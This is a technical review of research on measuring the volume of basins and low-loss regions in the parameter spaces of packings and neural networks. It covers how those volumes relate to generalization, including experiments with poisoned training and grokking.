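The researchers measured several hundred basins at each of eight densities, with the disks covering between 82.8% and 86% of the area. The gap between the entropies narrowed as the density fell, and the fitted curves met at about 82%, close to the density where the packing comes loose. They concluded that the conjecture holds exactly at that density but fails at higher ones.

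The meeting point is slightly extrapolated because it lies just below the lowest density at which they measured volumes. For larger systems, where measuring volumes at many densities would have taken too much computation, they relied on fluctuations in pressure. They also used FIRE to find the packings, and Suryadevara and colleagues later found that at this size FIRE often reaches a different minimum from steepest descent.

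### Correcting for the advantage of large basins

A random starting point lands in a basin with probability proportional to the basin's volume, so the average volume of the sampled basins is too high. Suppose a space of volume 100 contains one basin of volume 91 and nine basins of volume 1. The average basin volume is 10, but the average over random starting points is 82.9.

To correct for this, we average the reciprocals of the sampled volumes and take the reciprocal of the result:

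⟨v⟩ = 1 / ⟨1/v⟩(sampled).

In the example, the average reciprocal volume is 0.91/91 + 0.09/1 = 0.1, which gives the correct average volume of 10. Dividing the total volume of 100 by this average volume gives the number of basins, also 10.

The smallest basins dominate the average of 1/v, but random starting points almost never land in them. If the natural log-volumes of the sampled basins follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the main contribution comes from basins about σ standard deviations below the mean. With σ = 5, only about 1 in 3.5 million sampled basins is that small. Martiniani and colleagues therefore fit a smooth distribution to the log-volumes and apply the correction to the fitted curve. Different kinds of fit gave consistent counts, but they all extrapolate to basins too small to appear in the sample. Xu and colleagues warn that if many basins together fill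 a negligible share of the space, the sample will miss them altogether.

In the Edwards test, only log Ω depends on this correction. The other entropy is a volume-weighted average over basins, and random starting points already sample basins in proportion to their volume.

Training networks from random starting weights has the same bias toward large basins of attraction. The average volume measured across trained networks is therefore an average over the minima that training tends to reach, not over all minima.

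### What the theory of convex bodies guarantees

Mathematicians have proved that random walks can efficiently measure the volume of a convex region, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Martiniani and colleagues mention that computing the volume of a convex polytope exactly is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method probably doesn't exist. But in 1991, Dyer, Frieze and Kannan published a randomized algorithm that gets within any chosen percentage of the true volume with high probability. The number of membership checks it needs grows only as a power of the dimension n. The first bound was about n²³, and later work by Lovász, Vempala, Cousins and others lowered it to about n⁴, and to about n³ for bodies that are not too elongated.

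The algorithm resembles the method with springs. It intersects the n-dimensional region with a series of balls, starting with one that lies entirely inside the region and increasing the radius by a factor of 2^(1/n) each time. Each piece has at most twice the volume of the previous one, so a random walk in the larger piece spends at least half its time in the smaller. Multiplying the starting ball's volume by the measured ratios gives the total volume. For the 100-dimensional cube, this takes about 330 stages.

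Each ratio is at most two for any star-shaped neighborhood, convex or not, because shrinking the larger piece toward the anchor by a factor of 2^(1/n) puts it inside the smaller one. Convexity affects the speed of the walk, since a convex region has no bottlenecks where a walker could get stuck.

A star-shaped neighborhood can have severe bottlenecks, for example if it consists of two narrow cones that meet at the anchor. In n dimensions, only 2^(−n) of its volume lies within half its radius. With 1,000 dimensions that fraction is about 10^(−301), so a walker without a spring would practically never cross from one cone to the other. Swapping with walkers on stiff springs helps in this case, but no general theorem bounds the number of steps needed. Basins of attraction can be even less regular, with narrow passages far from the anchor, where pulling a walker toward the anchor may not help.

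The hypercube is convex, so the test on it is weak evidence of how well the method handles bottlenecks. Casiulis and Martiniani write that a single walk would take exponentially long to explore all 2ⁿ corners, but estimating the volume doesn't require visiting every corner. The agreement with brute force in small packings is better evidence of how the method handles irregular regions, although it covers only up to 32 dimensions.

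### Applying the method to neural networks

The amount of computation a membership check needs depends on how the basin is defined. For packings, one check typically takes hundreds of energy evaluations. For a network's basin of attraction, it takes a complete training run, so 10^8 steps would mean training the network 10^8 times.

With random batches, the same starting point can lead to different minima, so a basin's volume has to be defined as the probability of reaching its minimum, integrated over all starting points. *Monte Carlo sampling for stochastic weight functions* (2016) adapts the walks to random tests of whether a point belongs to the basin, and recovers the correct volume in an example where the volume is known.

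Checking whether a point is in a low-loss region or KL neighborhood takes only one evaluation of the loss or KL divergence. Scherlis and Belrose compared their preconditioners on a network with 4,810 weights, which would need about 2,000 walks by the n/√6 rule for the cube. At half a million steps each, with 1,000 examples per check, these walks would take about 10^16 arithmetic operations. A processor that sustained 10^13 operations per second would finish in under 20 minutes. A real neighborhood probably needs much longer walks than a cube, but computing a reference volume for a network of this size looks feasible.

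The walks would have to measure the same region as the estimate they check. A walker can reach points even when the straight line back to the anchor leaves the region, so it explores the whole connected component, including any low-loss paths to other trained networks. To keep it in the star-shaped neighborhood, each membership check would have to test several points along that line.

The method also needs a change when the region's volume is infinite, because a walker without a spring would drift away along flat directions. MBAR works with any bias, not only springs tied to the anchor, so we can end the series of walks with the Gaussian distribution of initial weights instead of k = 0. The result is the region's initialization measure.

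The largest packings had 381 dimensions, while Pythia 31M has about 30 million weights. The n/√6 rule would require 12 million walks for this model, and even the √n rule would require thousands. Each walk would need its own copy of the model.

Physicists have applied related tools to small networks. Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017), in *Perspective*, cataloged the minima of networks with three to six hidden units and found 162 minima for the smallest and 19,045 for the largest. They weighted each minimum using its Hessian, and noted that this approximation fails for a minimum with an exceptionally small curvature. The smallest network has only 28 weights, so it would suit the kind of brute-force check that Xu and colleagues made with disks. In 2024, Casiulis and Martiniani still listed deep networks as a possible future application of their method.

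### Langevin sampling as a reference

Scherlis and Belrose's proposed reference method, Langevin sampling with thermodynamic integration, uses gradients to guide the walk. Let q be the density of the starting weights and C the cost, here the KL divergence from the anchor. Instead of a hard edge at the threshold c, the method penalizes the cost with a strength β. Each step of size ε changes the weights θ by

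−(ε/2) ∇[βC(θ) − log q(θ)] + √ε · (standard Gaussian noise).

The walk then samples approximately from a density proportional to q·exp(−βC). The integral of this density over parameter space, Z(β), satisfies

log Z(β) = −∫₀^β ⟨C⟩_b db,

where ⟨C⟩_b is the average cost in a walk with penalty strength b. Z(β) is not quite the measure of the region where C is below c, but it gives an upper bound on it:

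log P(C < c) ≤ βc + log Z(β).

The bound holds for every β because exp(−βC) is larger than exp(−βc) everywhere in the region. It can also be very tight. If the cost is exactly quadratic and q is nearly constant across the region, the bound at the best β is too high by a factor of only about √(πn), roughly 10,000 for Pythia 31M. Importance sampling along random directions gives a lower bound, so the two methods together could bracket the true value.

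In practice, the upper bound is reliable only if the walks' average costs are accurate. If the walks at low β get stuck where the cost is high, Z(β) comes out too small and the bound can fail. For Pythia 31M and a threshold of 0.01 nats, the best β is n/(2c), or about 1.5 billion. Computing the gradient on a small random batch takes less computation, but a β this large magnifies the error in that gradient, which can then overwhelm the noise that the method adds on purpose. As of April 2025, EleutherAI's palamedes package had not yet supplied a reference value for Pythia.

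## Measuring the total volume of good and bad solutions

We can measure how much of the parameter space that fits the training data also does well on test data. This total covers every basin, not just the one around a single trained network, so measuring it requires no anchor or star-shaped neighborhood. It includes good solutions scattered across many small basins.

The test compares the network SGD finds with a typical network that fits the training data. Suppose a million networks fit a training set, and 990,000 of them classify about 70% of test images correctly while the other 10,000 classify 90% correctly. A network drawn at random will almost certainly get about 70%. If SGD's network also gets about 70%, volume alone could explain the result, but if it gets 90%, SGD favors a rare kind of solution.

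### Guess and check

Guess and check is the most direct way to sample the fitting region by volume. It redraws all the weights until the network fits. The fraction of draws that fit also estimates the region's size. If 2,000 of 100 million draws fit, the region fills about 1/50,000 of the box of allowed weights.

Chiang and colleagues reported that networks found this way reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's when there were few training examples. For larger training sets and more classes, they used other gradient-free searches, such as pattern search, which changes one weight at a time. Those networks also generalized about as well as SGD's. As their slides acknowledge, these experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis, because a search that starts from its best solution so far does not sample solutions in proportion to their volume.

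Their comparison with SGD depends on how they grouped the networks. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying a layer's weights by a large positive number does not change the predicted class, but it pushes the loss toward zero if the network classifies the data correctly. They therefore rescaled each layer's weights to a standard size before computing the loss, sorted the networks into bins by this normalized loss, and compared SGD with guessing within each bin. They note that SGD would do much better without the bins, because most guessed networks have higher losses.

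This is a significant concession, because if volume explains generalization, the whole sample of networks that fit the training data should do about as well as SGD. Agreement within a loss bin shows only that SGD has no further advantage once we account for its lower loss.

### The effect of SGD's starting weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that SGD had also been at a disadvantage in these experiments. They collected 2,000 LeNets from each method, all of which fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

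| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights uniform between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, properly scaled starting weights | 96.3% |

Chiang and colleagues had drawn weights from the range −1 to 1. Weights that large produce large outputs, so once the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss and its gradient are almost zero. SGD then practically stops while some training images are still close to the boundary between the classes. Kaiming initialization, the usual choice, scales each layer's starting weights to avoid this. Using it made no real difference to guess and check, because the scale of a layer doesn't affect which class the network predicts.

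The gap of 13.5 points is far too large to be sampling noise. Even if the accuracies of individual networks had a standard deviation of ten points, the average over 2,000 of them would have a standard error of only about 0.2 points. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted the training data, but SGD still improved their test accuracy in almost all cases. Peleg and Hein conclude that the solutions SGD finds fill only a small part of the fitting region.

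Peleg and Hein then varied the size of LeNets, fully connected networks and small ResNets. Wider networks did better when trained with SGD, but guess and check gave about the same accuracy at nearly every width. The probability that a random draw of weights fits the data also stayed the same. Extra width therefore seems to help through SGD rather than by increasing the volume of good solutions. Deeper networks did worse with guess and check, and either worse or about the same with SGD. They were also less likely to fit the data by chance. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, and stress that it may be different with more data.

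Chiang and colleagues, again comparing networks within bins, had reported that guess and check improves with width. Peleg and Hein reproduced this result, then changed the normalization, dividing the output by its steepest slope with respect to the input image, measured on the training and test images. With these bins, the accuracy of guess and check fell as the networks became wider. Since the choice of normalization can reverse the trend, Peleg and Hein rely mainly on average accuracy, which needs no bins.

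Guess and check needs so many guesses that all this evidence comes from tasks with two classes and at most 32 training images. With more classes, the number of guesses grows even faster as images are added. Picking one of ten classes at random for each image would label 30 images correctly about once in 10^30 tries, and 600 images once in 10^600. We also learn little about rare solutions from guess and check. If fewer than one fitting network in 10,000 generalizes as well as SGD's, a sample of 2,000 will probably contain none.

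### The Wang–Landau algorithm

The Wang–Landau algorithm, a 2001 method from physics, can measure regions far too small to find by random guessing. It estimates the density of states, g(A, Q), which is the amount of parameter space where the network has training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. If every weight is either −1 or +1, g(A, Q) is the number of weight settings with those accuracies, and the values of g add up to 2ⁿ for n weights.

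If we knew g, we could run a random walk that visits each weight setting with probability proportional to 1/g(A, Q). The walk would spend equal time on each pair of accuracies, whether a trillion settings produce that pair or only ten. Since g is what we want to find, the algorithm improves its estimate of g during the walk.

It starts with g = 1 for every pair (A, Q), an empty histogram H of visits, and a factor f = e ≈ 2.718. It then repeats these steps:

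1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights.
2. Compute the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)). Otherwise, keep the old weights.
4. For the pair (A, Q) where the walk now is, multiply g by f and add 1 to H.

Step 4 makes the current pair look larger, so the walk becomes less likely to return to it and spreads out to pairs it has visited less. From time to time, the algorithm checks whether the histogram is flat. A common criterion is that the smallest count is at least 80% of the average. Once the histogram is flat enough, the algorithm clears it, replaces f with √f, and continues with smaller corrections. It stops when f is very close to 1.

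A small example shows why the acceptance rule works. Take ten binary weights and let Q be the number of weights equal to +1, so g(8) = 45 and g(9) = 10. From a setting with eight +1s, a random flip leads to nine with probability 2/10, and the walk always accepts it. From nine, a flip leads to eight with probability 9/10, and the walk accepts it with probability 10/45. Each move therefore has probability 0.2 per step, so the walk spends equal time at 8 and 9 even though g(8) is 4.5 times as large as g(9).

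A single walk can take very long to cross a wide range of accuracies. Replica exchange divides the range into overlapping windows and runs one walk in each. Now and then, two neighboring walks propose to swap their weight settings, provided both settings lie in the overlap. If walk 1 is at x with estimate g₁ and walk 2 is at y with estimate g₂, they swap with probability

min(1, [g₁(x) g₂(y)] / [g₁(y) g₂(x)]).

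This is similar to the swaps between walkers on springs, with accuracy windows in place of spring stiffnesses. Each walk gives log g within its window up to an unknown additive constant, so we shift the curves up or down until they agree where the windows overlap.

A flat histogram shows that the walk has visited all accuracies about equally often. The walk may still have missed some kinds of network with a given accuracy, if they lie in parts of parameter space that it never reached. Running the algorithm several times from different starting points partially checks for this.

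### How much space fits the training data

In *Density of states in neural networks*, Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) used the algorithm to count binary weight settings by their number of training errors. Even for a single-layer network with 100 weights, listing all 2^100 settings at one per nanosecond would take more than 10^13 years. Their walks covered the entire range of errors, so they could scale the counts to add up to the known total number of settings. This gives the share of parameter space that fits the training data, not just the ratio between two regions.

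The share depends strongly on the data. For two overlapping clouds of points, most weight settings got about half the examples wrong. As Mele and colleagues moved the clouds apart, the density developed two peaks, one where the network got every example right and one where it got every example wrong. The peaks mirror each other because reversing the signs of all the weights in a single-layer network reverses all its answers. Mislabeling some of the points moved the peaks back toward the middle. Random weights are therefore much more likely to fit an easy task than a hard or noisy one. But Mele and colleagues did not measure test accuracy, so their counts cannot separate good solutions from bad ones.

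### How the gap changes with more training data

Pakman and colleagues measured both accuracies together. They used three image networks with binary weights: a base model with 75,958 weights, a deeper one with 76,282 and a wider one with 151,862. They trained each on 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST or from Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), split equally among the ten classes. Each test set had 10,000 images.

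Each proposal flipped three to nine weights, and the walks accepted about 40% of proposals. Four or six walks ran at a time, each on its own GPU, until log f had fallen from 1 to 2^(−17). For the base model on 300 MNIST images, four walks covered test accuracies from 62% to 72% in overlapping windows about four points wide. The longest run took 645 hours, or nearly four weeks, and 969 million steps per walk. Every step evaluates the network on all the training and test images, so each walk in that run made about 10^13 image evaluations.

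They took the peak of g among networks with perfect training accuracy as the result of random sampling, because the density falls off so quickly on both sides that a randomly chosen network that fits the training data would almost certainly be close to the peak. They then trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, which computes outputs with binary weights but applies updates to real-valued ones. For the base model on MNIST, random sampling reached 28.5%, 66.6% and 75.0% test accuracy as the training set grew, and gradient descent on the full training set reached 58.7%, 83.2% and 88.5%.

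The table shows how much training with gradients beat random sampling, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is for gradient descent on the full training set, and the second is for SGD.

| Dataset and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 / 27.4 | 16.6 / 11.7 | 13.5 / 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 / 16.7 | 8.3 / 6.5 | 12.6 / 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 / 27.1 | 15.4 / 14.9 | 11.9 / 10.2 |
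| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 / 24.6 | 14.4 / 7.3 | 9.1 / 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 / 17.5 | 11.3 / 6.1 | 5.4 / 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 / 25.6 | 15.5 / 14.9 | 11.5 / 11.7 |

Every gap shrank from 30 to 300 images. From 300 to 600, eight of the twelve gaps shrank and four grew. The largest increase was for the deeper model on MNIST, from 8.3 to 12.6 points with full gradient descent. Gradient descent's accuracy on that model had a spread of 4 to 6 points, so the increase could be noise. The other three increases, all with SGD, were about one point or less.

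Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce, and that the typical fitting network catches up as the training set grows. But part of the narrowing comes from measuring the gap in percentage points, since two accuracies that both approach 100% must converge. The ratio of test errors grew on MNIST, where a typical fitting base model made 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

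The result also depends on how well the comparison networks were trained, as it did for Chiang and colleagues. With 600 MNIST images, the base model trailed full gradient descent by 13.5 points but SGD by only 6.7. SGD was less accurate than full gradient descent and varied more between runs, so weak SGD results may explain much of the base model's apparent catching up.

To save computation, Pakman and colleagues measured g only in a range about ten points wide around the peak. In 15 of the 18 comparisons with full gradient descent, gradient descent's accuracy fell outside this range. Their curves show that solutions as good as gradient descent's are rare among fitting networks, but usually not how rare. For every network and both datasets, the curves narrowed as the training set grew, so fitting networks became more alike in test accuracy.

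### The high-entropy advantage

Other physicists have found cases where the typical low-loss network does better than one found by SGD. They call the logarithm of the density of states the entropy, so a high-entropy network is one of a very common kind. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), an early example, applied the Wang–Landau algorithm to a small network that had to separate points on a spiral. At zero training error or very low training loss, the most common networks had very high test accuracy, and adding layers raised it further.

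In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this to several machine learning tasks. For continuous weights, they used a version of the algorithm based on molecular dynamics, the standard way to simulate moving atoms. They treated the weights as the positions of particles with momentum, and used the estimated density to determine the forces on them. Among networks with low training loss, the high-entropy ones generally did better on test data than networks trained with SGD, a result they call the high-entropy advantage.

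The advantage was smaller in wider networks. Pakman and colleagues point out that in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough. This fits Peleg and Hein's finding that width helps SGD more than it helps random sampling. Pakman and colleagues did find that random sampling was more accurate in the wider model in five of six cases, but by at most 2.4 points. The evidence for the volume hypothesis is therefore weakest for wide networks, which are the kind people usually use in practice.

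Pakman and colleagues attribute the conflict between Peleg and Hein's results and those of Yang and colleagues to training-set size, because Yang and colleagues used a much larger training set. The conflict may also arise partly because Peleg and Hein included every network with perfect training accuracy, while Yang and colleagues sorted networks by training loss. Among networks with perfect training accuracy, those with lower loss tend to do better on test data, as Chiang and colleagues also observed. The typical network in a region of very low loss can therefore do better than the typical network in the larger region of perfect accuracy. This difference in selection cannot explain the trend that Pakman and colleagues found, because they required perfect accuracy at every training-set size.

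Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, applied the same ideas to grokking, or delayed generalization. A liquid that cools too quickly becomes a glass, stuck in an arrangement that it leaves only very slowly. They argue that gradient-based training "cools" the weights too quickly and traps the network in a solution that does not generalize. They found a larger high-entropy advantage in grokking than in the earlier work. They also built an experimental optimizer, WanD, based on Wang–Landau molecular dynamics. It removed the delay without constraining the weights and found solutions that generalize even though their weights are large.

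If this account is right, good solutions in grokking fill more of the low-loss region than bad ones, but ordinary training still takes a long time to reach them. The volume of good solutions alone would then not explain when a network generalizes.

### Why typical solutions can generalize

There is also a theoretical reason to expect good solutions to fill more space than bad ones once the training set is large enough. A bad network, meaning one that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of inputs, gets m random training examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). On average, the bad networks that still fit the training set therefore fill at most a share e^(−εm) of the box of allowed weights. The good networks, which compute the correct function, always fit, so they keep their share p of the box. They fill more space than the bad ones once εm is well above log(1/p),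 which is why the number of examples that guess and check needs is proportional to log(1/p).

For example, suppose good networks fill a fraction p = 10^(−1000) of the box, and we call a network bad if it is wrong on at least 10% of inputs. With 30,000 training examples, the bad networks that fit the examples fill on average at most 10^(−1303) of the box, or 10^(−303) times the volume of the good ones. With 1,000 examples, the bound on the bad networks is only about 10^(−43), so they could still fill far more of the box than the good ones.

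The size of p depends on how simple the correct function is. Suppose a network with D layers of w units can compute it, but we use one with D layers of W units. In each layer, w units can copy the small network, and the others can have almost any incoming weights as long as the w units in the next layer give them weights near zero. Only about wWD of the roughly W²D weights then need particular values. With w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 10, about 100,000 of the ten million weights are constrained.

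Buzaglo and colleagues turned this into a proof in 2024 for weights that can take only a fixed set of values. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends it to continuous weights drawn uniformly from −M to M. Fixing even one continuous weight at an exact value leaves a region of zero volume, so the proof must also show that the small network still works after small changes to its weights. If the small network has d layers, the error of a random fitting network is then at most about wdWD/m, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants.

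The theory also covers training sets with some wrong labels. If a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, the error bound for large m is roughly that fraction times the width W. With 1% wrong labels and a width of 100, the bound is about 1, so it guarantees nothing. Even with clean labels, the bound gets weaker as the network gets wider. Since it is only an upper limit, this is compatible with experiments in which width made little difference to random sampling. The theory shows that a typical network that fits the training data can generalize given enough data, but not that it generalizes as well as a network trained with SGD.

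### The measure still matters

Unlike measuring one basin, measuring the total volume requires no search for an edge and automatically includes every permuted copy of each solution. But which solutions count as typical always depends on the measure. Pakman and colleagues give every binary setting equal weight. For continuous weights, Madhow and Wang assume a uniform distribution over a box, and guess and check needs a distribution to draw from.

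If the only requirement is perfect training accuracy, the results may not depend much on the distribution the weights are drawn from. Peleg and Hein drew weights from uniform distributions of three different widths and from a Gaussian, and guess and check gave similar test accuracies each time. For ReLU networks without biases, the width of the uniform distribution cannot matter, because scaling a layer's weights by a positive factor doesn't change the predicted classes.

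The size of the box does matter with a loss threshold. Making the box ten times as wide in every direction multiplies the outputs of a five-layer network of this kind by 10^5. Many networks that were barely right on every training example then have almost no loss, so they join the low-loss region. This can change the typical network in that region, even though the architecture, training data and threshold stay the same.

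## Measured volumes of generalizing and memorizing networks

Most volume measurements compare the neighborhoods of individual trained networks that generalize to different degrees. The first comparisons found larger neighborhoods around the networks that generalized. Later ones found smaller neighborhoods around the better network when it had seen more data or trained for longer.

Nearly all of these measurements use random directions, so they mainly compare how fast the loss or KL divergence rises in typical directions.

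### Poisoned networks on SVHN and the swiss roll

Huang and colleagues made bad minima by training on two sets of images at once. If the network gives the correct class a probability p, an ordinary training image contributes −log p to the loss. An image from the poison set contributes −log(1 − p), which is small when the correct class gets a low probability. The total loss is

L = (1 − β) · (average of −log p over the training set) + β · (average of −log(1 − p) over the poison set).

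If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on training images and 0.1 on poison images, the average loss is 0.105 on both sets. The poison factor β is the share of each batch that comes from the poison set. Huang and colleagues varied β to get networks that fitted the training set but differed in test accuracy.

They first did this on the swiss roll, a toy task of separating two classes of points arranged in a spiral. They saved a six-layer network after every tenth pass through the data, then continued training from each saved network with the poisoned loss. They found bad minima close to every saved network. These minima fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on test data, compared with 50% for guessing and 98.5% for ordinary SGD.

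They then measured volumes around good and bad minima, using ten training runs for the swiss roll and four for SVHN. On both tasks, the distance to the edge shrank as test accuracy fell, and log-volume correlated strongly with generalization at several loss thresholds. The gap of at least 10,000 orders of magnitude on SVHN comes from these measurements.

Four runs are few, but the trend across many values of β makes a chance result unlikely. A bigger problem is that every network had the same loss threshold, though the loss at the anchor may have differed between networks. If a clean network had a training loss of 0.001 and a poisoned one 0.01, that difference alone would produce a volume gap of about 5,600 orders of magnitude at a threshold of 0.1, in a network the size of the CIFAR-10 model.

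Huang and colleagues attribute the volume gap to the margin, the distance between the training points and the boundary where the network's predicted class changes. In the bad swiss-roll networks, many training points sat on small islands or at the tips of peninsulas, surrounded by the other class. A slight change to the weights moves the boundary past such points, so the loss rises quickly.

The correct solution doesn't always have the larger margin. In another experiment, they arranged red and blue points in rings that a circle could separate. Training found the circle when the gap between the inner rings was wide, but after they narrowed the gap, it found irregular boundaries that picked out the red points one by one and stayed away from the more numerous blue ones. A circle would have passed very close to every point on the inner rings, so they argue that its basin would have been too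 small to find. They did not report a volume for the circle, but the example suggests that a simple, correct solution can have a small basin.

### A poisoned ConvNeXt on CIFAR-10

Scherlis and Belrose repeated the poisoning experiment on ConvNeXt Atto, which has 3.4 million weights. They used KL neighborhoods with a threshold of 0.01 nats, which avoids the problem of unequal starting losses, and measured their volume under the Gaussian distribution of starting weights. At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume.

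They measured the KL divergence on 1,024 held-out images outside the poison set. They also report the comparison on clean training images, where the two networks behave almost identically. They consider this second comparison the best test of the method as a practical tool, because it can detect poor generalization without examples of the network's mistakes.

For much of training, until about step 30,000, the poisoned network had a larger volume than the clean one and a worse loss on all the datasets. Scherlis and Belrose think the poison term was slowing down learning, and with it the usual decline in volume. Around step 30,000, the poisoned network's losses on the validation and poison sets began to diverge strongly. It then overfitted, and its volume fell below the clean network's.

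The estimates without preconditioning are weak evidence, because a single outlier determined the clean network's estimate and brought it almost into the range of the preconditioned ones. The preconditioned comparison does not depend on this outlier, but the preconditioner may match the shape of the neighborhood better for the clean network than for the poisoned one. It comes from Adam's record of squared gradients during training, and for the poisoned network those gradients presumably include the poison term.

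The Gaussian measure's penalty on large weights could also contribute to the gap. If the clean network's weights were about as large as a typical initial draw and the poisoned network's were 1% larger, the penalty would be about 15,000 orders of magnitude. The experiment compares only one clean network with one poisoned network.

### Wrong labels compared with more correct data

Fan, Sandlund and Ko's *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* tested how wrong labels and additional correct data affect volume. To test wrong labels, they added mislabeled images to a training set of 6,000 MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, then measured the volume of the trained networks using the loss on the original images only. Adding about 3% mislabeled images, or roughly 180 for MNIST, was enough to make the volume noticeably smaller. The only exceptions were some CIFAR-10 runs with very few mislabeled images, which they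 attribute to low test accuracy and numerical error.

They then added correctly labeled images instead. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images got 97.7% of test images right, and one trained on only 60 got 67.5%. But the network trained on 60 images had the larger volume when they measured both volumes using the loss on those 60 images. The same thing happened on CIFAR-10, where the network trained on 50 images had 19.7% test accuracy and the one trained on all 50,000 had 52.8%.

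On both datasets, the shortest distance measured in a random direction around the small-data networks was greater than the longest around the networks trained on the full dataset. The loss therefore rises more slowly around the small-data networks in typical directions, not just in a few unusual ones. However, these measurements provide little information about the flattest directions, which could contain most of the volume.

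Fan and colleagues also found that a small number of mislabeled images reduced the volume much more than the same number of correctly labeled ones. They conclude that most sharp minima generalize badly but a few generalize very well. They compare finding the good ones with little data to searching for "needles in a haystack".

### The power law in dataset size

When Fan and colleagues measured each network on its own training set, the neighborhoods shrank steadily as the training set grew. The loss is an average over examples, so this isn't just the effect of adding up more terms. Over three orders of magnitude, the largest distance r to the edge roughly followed

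r ∝ D^α,

where D is the number of training examples and α is negative. The table lists the exponents and the factor by which r shrinks when the training set becomes 1,000 times larger. The last column gives test accuracy with 0.1% and with 100% of the data.

| Task and network | α | Shrinkage of r | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.1835 | 3.6 | 67.5% / 97.7% |
| MNIST, fully connected, SGD | −0.1447 | 2.7 | 68.1% / 97.9% |
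| MNIST, convolutional | −0.0853 | 1.8 | 70.5% / 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.3394 | 10.4 | 19.7% / 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.2339 | 5.0 | 23.0% / 75.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | −0.3747 | 13.3 | 63.9% / 88.2% |

The networks were trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights at each step, except those marked SGD in the table. The trend was similar on SVHN, but the paper lists the same exponent and test accuracies for SVHN as for Fashion-MNIST, probably by mistake.

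On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, convolutional networks generalized better than fully connected ones, and their neighborhoods shrank less. Fan and colleagues suggest that when an architecture suits the task, even a small dataset produces a loss landscape similar to that of the full distribution, so adding data changes the landscape less.

The exponents are not very stable, and they depend on the length of training as well as on the loss threshold and filter normalization. Training the fully connected MNIST network for 5,000 epochs (passes through the training set) changed its exponent from −0.1835 to −0.2116. This adds about 20,000 orders of magnitude to the drop in volume for a thousandfold increase in data. The direction of the trend is well supported, but it's hard to attach much meaning to a particular exponent.

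### Where training does not find the largest neighborhood

For the image datasets, the network trained on a given amount of data always had a larger neighborhood in the loss landscape for that data than networks trained on more data. The volume hypothesis could then explain why training on little data never produces the better networks found with more data. Their neighborhoods would be too small for training to find.

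This pattern did not always hold for the swiss roll and for arithmetic modulo 97. With enough training data, the minima that training found sometimes had smaller volumes than minima found with even more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many of these small minima, so that their total volume is still large. They didn't count the minima, so this explanation is untested. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute by measuring single neighborhoods, because any unexpectedly small volume could be explained by a large number of minima.

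Measurement noise may be a simpler explanation. On these two tasks, the volumes varied about as much between random seeds as between dataset sizes. For the swiss roll, changing the loss threshold could change which network appeared to have the larger volume.

Volumes can grow with more data. Fan and colleagues trained networks on datasets in which some classes were much more common than others. When they measured a network's volume on a small, balanced subset and then added examples until the original imbalance returned, the volume grew.

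### Comparisons with the same training data

When the training data stay fixed, networks with larger volumes usually generalize better. On MNIST, small batches produced networks with larger volumes and higher test accuracy than large batches did. Fan and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that lowers the highest loss near the current weights instead of the loss at those weights. SAM produced networks with larger neighborhoods than AdamW did and modestly improved test accuracy, with the largest improvement on the swiss roll with little data.

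The relationship between volume and accuracy is much weaker when networks differ only in their random seed. For 50 networks trained on each of four fixed datasets (1,000 and 11,000 MNIST images, and 50 and 800 swiss-roll points), the correlation was noisy and depended on the task and the amount of data. It was stronger where accuracy varied more between seeds. These measurements used only 50 directions per network, which may have caused some of the noise.

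On MNIST, SGD generally found smaller neighborhoods than AdamW, but its test accuracy was slightly higher, at 97.9% compared with 97.7%. The difference in accuracy is too small to prove much, but it doesn't support a general rule that networks in larger neighborhoods generalize better.

### Volume during grokking

Grokking separates fitting the training data from generalizing, so it seems like a good test of whether volume tracks generalization. Fan and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on modular arithmetic, using about a third of the data. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, the training loss barely changed while test accuracy rose sharply. The volume fell steadily and by a large amount over the same period, and it had already begun to fall while test accuracy was still flat. They found the same pattern with 31% and 30% of the data, where generalization took longer.

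This is evidence against one simple account of grokking, in which the network moves among many small basins until it happens to reach a large one that generalizes. On that account, the volume should have risen when test accuracy did. Longer training doesn't always reduce volume this much. For MNIST networks, it changed the volume only slightly.

EleutherAI's modular addition experiments used KL neighborhoods and a Gaussian measure. Volumes also fell in these experiments, but they did not predict how well a network learned. Volume therefore falls during this kind of training under two different definitions, but neither definition supports using volume to tell whether a network has generalized.

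The fall in volume is compatible with the generalizing network having learned a simple rule, even though larger volumes are linked to simplicity. It is also compatible with work by DeMoss and colleagues, cited by Fan and colleagues, in which the complexity of networks, measured by compression, decreased during grokking. Volume gives the length of only one kind of description, which specifies each weight to the necessary precision. A network that carries out a simple algorithm can have a much shorter description and still be sensitive to small changes in its weights.

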